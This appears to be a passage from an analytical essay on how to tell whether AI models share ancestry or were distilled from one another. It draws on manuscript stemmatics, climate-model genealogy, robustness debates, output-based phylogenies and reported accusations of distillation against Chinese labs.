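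Agreement on arbitrary or wrong choices is the best evidence of common descent, unless unrelated engineers would often make the same choices anyway.

### Shared errors in manuscripts

Textual critics, who reconstruct lost originals from surviving copies, have long used this rule. Before printing, scribes copied books by hand, including the mistakes of earlier scribes. Two manuscripts with the same correct word may have inherited it separately from the original. But if both lack the same half-sentence, either one descends from the other or both descend from an earlier copy that lacked it.

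Some mistakes are easy for two scribes to make independently, though. When two nearby lines end in the same word, a scribe's eye can jump from the first to the second and skip the text between them. Critics therefore give such omissions little weight.

The circle bug in the coding agents' programs resembles this kind of slip, because it is an easy mistake to make with a familiar textbook formula. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a better counterpart to the missing half-sentence, a pair of models that gave the same wrong answer on almost every exam question both missed. Any one of those answers might have been tempting, but the average pair of models gave the same wrong answer far less often.

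### Climate models that share code

Climate scientists face the same problem but have better records. Research groups around the world build models of the atmosphere and oceans, and projections often average them with equal weight. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) tested how independent these models are. They grouped the models by how similarly temperature and precipitation varied over space and time in control simulations, in which greenhouse gases and other outside influences stay constant. They found strong similarities among models from the same institution, successive versions of one model, and models that used versions of the same atmospheric component.

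Two years later, Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013) found that most models in the next generation were still closely tied to their predecessors. Some groups also exchanged ideas and code. According to PCIC's *Climate Model Genealogy* (2024), a group may receive another's code directly or reproduce it from published results. AI companies similarly adopt rivals' published attention designs.

Agreement between climate models should count for less when they share code. Suppose seven of ten models share an atmospheric component and project 4 degrees of warming, while three unrelated models project 3 degrees. The plain average is 3.7 degrees. Counting the seven related models as one lowers it to 3.25. But those seven differ in other respects, so they should probably count as more than one model and fewer than seven.

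Masson and Knutti could compare their clusters with documented histories. Outsiders can't do this for Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the companies keep most of the relevant history secret.

Even a unanimous result may not establish much. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models would show that a prediction is probably true, justify more confidence in it, or make the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that climate models did not meet the conditions for these arguments when they agreed on an interesting hypothesis about future change. *Robustness of climate models* explains the worry that the models may agree because of a systematic error. Parker's conclusion is only about what agreement adds, and the case for human-caused warming also rests on physics and observations.

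The philosopher Corey Dethier attributes the problem to relying on agreement rather than to the models themselves, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. The same seems true of coding agents. Running two proposed designs under realistic load would reveal more about the designs' quality than counting how many agents recommend each.

### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether agreement among imperfect models can support a conclusion. In a 1966 passage that Harris quotes, the population biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model simplifies, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

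Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that scientists rarely know that one of the models is true. If one is, whatever they all imply is true, but if all of them are false, their agreement may come from something they share rather than from the world. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, reports that Orzack and Sober also found the idea of robustness poorly defined.

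Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, defended a more limited claim about models that share a core of plausible assumptions but differ in their other assumptions. If those other assumptions cover all the reasonable alternatives and every model gives the same result, the result follows from the core alone, so anyone who trusts the core should trust the result. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, also sided with Levins and called robustness analysis a tool for "if not confirmation, then something near enough". Harris lists Michael Weisberg and Elisabeth Lloyd among later defenders of the method and Nancy Cartwright among its critics.

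Levins's reply seems right, but it gives little reason to trust agreement among AI models. Frontier models differ in their makers, starting weights and some of their data, but they share public web text. If they all recommend the same database, the recommendation probably doesn't depend on which company trained the model. It may still depend on the shared web text, which a sceptical engineer would most want to vary.

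### What each cause predicts

Researchers can do better than count agreements if they change the conditions under which models agree. The four candidate causes predict different results:

| Change | One good solution | Shared data | Similar architecture and training | Descent from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on different data | Agreement remains | Agreement falls | General leanings remain | Agreement remains if the other model's outputs stay in the data |
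| Use a newly invented language or library | Agents agree once they have the manual | Agents carry over the same old habits | Same leanings, even without relevant data | Agreement mainly where the other model's outputs offer a guide |
| Make the obvious choice wrong | All agents switch | Agents tend to keep it | Agents keep it if training favours familiar answers | The descendant repeats its source's mistake |
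| Compare with human engineers | People agree with the agents | People agree if they learned from the same material | People often differ | People lack the source model's quirks |

No single test separates all four explanations. Engineers who learned from the same tutorials as the models will agree with them whether or not the tutorials are right. A model trained on enough AI-written text will look much like one that a company deliberately distilled from another model.

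The first test would require retraining frontier coding agents on different data, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Experiments that vary the training data mostly use small models or image models.

Nobody seems to have run the second test either. The closest evidence is an anecdote in a comment on the LessWrong post *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*. The commenter asks models to write obscure programs that are probably absent from their training data, and finds that Claude and OpenAI's models tend to aim for the same visuals and descriptive text. For a task involving the colour green, both use the word "verdant". The program would work without that word, so a single best solution can't explain the match. But this is one person's impression, without counts or a comparison group.

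There is some evidence on the third test. Models kept choosing Python even for projects it doesn't suit, as shared data would predict. Ong and Vikati's survey in English and Chinese suggests the opposite for some tools, because several standard Western services don't work properly in China. When they asked in Chinese about text messages and notifications, Chinese providers made up 54% of Claude's picks, 55% of Kimi's and 56% of GLM's. For payments, the shares were 36%, 33% and 39%.

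The agents agreed less where the Western product still worked. For maps, Kimi and GLM most often named the Chinese service Amap, in 63% and 80% of their Chinese answers. Claude most often named Google Maps, in 70% of its Chinese answers, and named Amap in 53%. We would expect this if a practical constraint forced the agreement on text messages. The agents presumably learned about the constraint from text, so shared data also contributed. Each figure comes from only 10 to 30 answers, and the near-identical percentages for text messages are partly due to chance.

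The fourth test is becoming harder to run because engineers now consult the same models. In *Latent Powers*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes asking two models how to run custom software on a cheap adapter that connects a phone to a car. Both pointed him to a little-known project called CatPlay. Around the same time, an acquaintance had started something similar after models pointed to the same community. Ronacher wonders whether such ideas are obvious or whether the models steer people towards them. A fair comparison with humans would now need engineers who work without AI, or code written before chatbots became common.

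### Family trees from outputs

If related models share arbitrary habits, researchers should be able to reconstruct a family tree from what the models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) borrows its method from genetics. It gives models the same openings of text or code, which it calls genes, and compares the models' continuations. It assigns a small distance to pairs of models that often continue in the same way.

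The hard part is turning distances into a tree, because the two closest models aren't always the most closely related. Suppose A and B descend from one model and C and D from another, but B and D have changed much more since then. The distances might be:

| Pair | Distance |
|---|---|
| A and C | 3 |
| A and B | 5 |
| C and D | 5 |
| A and D | 6 |
| B and C | 6 |
| B and D | 9 |

A and C are closest, though they come from different families. Neighbour-joining corrects for this by also considering how far each model is from all the others. With four models, it doubles the distance between two of them and subtracts each one's total distance to the other three. The score is 2 × 5 − 14 − 20 = −24 for A and B, and 2 × 3 − 14 − 14 = −22 for A and C. C and D also score −24. The method joins a pair with the lowest score, so it correctly joins A with B rather than with C.

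*PhyloLM* tested its tree reconstruction on a model family with a known history, using only the five latest models. The reconstructed tree was very similar to the true one, except that it had the wrong ancestor at the root. On a larger set that included 111 open models, the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Pythia, Qwen and Bloom families formed distinct branches.

*LLM DNA* (2025) applied neighbour-joining to a different measure of how models behave. The resulting tree, built without release dates, roughly recovered the order of models from 2023 to 2025 and the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The Qwen and Gemma branches were longer than the Llama ones, which suggests faster change. But *LLM DNA* placed the root at the midpoint of the tree, which is reliable only if all branches change at about the same speed. The tree is therefore better evidence of which models are related than of which came first.

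Recovering known families is also a fairly easy test, because models in a family usually share a maker and much of their data, and sometimes their starting weights. Neighbour-joining produces a tree from any set of distances, even if the models have no common ancestor. And a model trained on the outputs of several others has several parents, but a tree can show only one.

### Evidence of distillation between companies

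Companies can also look for distillation in their own records. In early 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). OpenAI repeated the accusation to a US House committee in February 2026. Google reported similar activity that month but named no company, according to Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats*.

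Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives far larger numbers than the company's February accusations. The table adds two labs' figures from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The daily averages are calculated as if each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
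|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the supporting details are hard to explain innocently. In February, Anthropic reported that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If these reports are accurate, they are far stronger evidence of distillation than any similarity in the models' answers could be. But outsiders can't inspect the records, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those exchanges changed the resulting models.

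Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made broader claims the same September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accuse six Chinese firms of running such campaigns and call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy. They list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the sources for Moonshot's Kimi models.

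Some of the advisory's dates don't fit. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 became available on June 9, 2026, and people were testing Kimi K3 by mid-July, so this data probably affected only the last stages of training.

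China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who saw no evidence for the accusation about that model, and some who pointed to its technical innovations. The article appeared in July, before the agencies and Anthropic published their accounts in September.

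The models' own behaviour is weaker evidence. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 runs when asked what it was. Three days later it no longer did, probably because Moonshot had changed something on its servers. The paper also cites probes by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which Kimi K3 gave dated version names for Claude that Claude models never use for themselves. Such names appear in records of exchanges with Claude, but also in public code.

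In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models claimed to be a different model at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek on another. Anthropic is unlikely to have distilled both, so text from the web can apparently also cause a model to give the wrong name.

Arbitrary habits of style are more informative. The persona study counted how often models used certain phrases and punctuation:

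| Share of responses | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.2 told it is Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening such as "I want to be direct with you" | 88% | 0% | 11% | 12% | 42% |
| "I appreciate" | 1% | 0% | 21% | 11% | 61% |
| Long dashes | 0% | 92% | 95% | 54% | 93% |

Kimi's punctuation matches GPT-5.2's, and Kimi rarely uses Claude's typical opening. GLM writes more like Claude when told that it is Claude, but it uses "I appreciate" far more than Sonnet does, so it seems to have learned an exaggerated version of Claude's style. The researchers chose these markers by hand. They also compared Kimi with Sonnet 4.6, but the agencies' allegation concerns Fable 5, which may write differently.

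Engineering choices show no clear trace of Claude either. In English, only Claude and Kimi among Ong and Vikati's three agents agreed on a tool for 16.2% of all the questions, only Kimi and GLM for 14.5%, and only Claude and GLM for 11.7%. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The likelihood rule also applies to Kimi's 22-to-18 split between Claude's and Codex's picks in their separate test. If distillation made Kimi side with Claude 75% of the time, that split would be about 35 times less likely than if Kimi had no preference. If distillation raised the rate only to 60%, the split would be about as likely as with no preference. The test is therefore good evidence against a strong preference for Claude's tools, but almost no evidence for or against a mild one. Distillation could also improve a model's reasoning or coding without changing which database it recommends.

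A further problem for all these comparisons is that answers attributed to one model may have come from another. Anthropic reported in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot reportedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This might explain some of the cases in which Kimi called itself Claude, although its writing style is evidence against that. DeepSeek reportedly selected requests that came through coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, which researchers also use to test coding agents. Some of the measured agreement between DeepSeek and Claude could therefore come from comparing Claude's answers with other answers from Claude.
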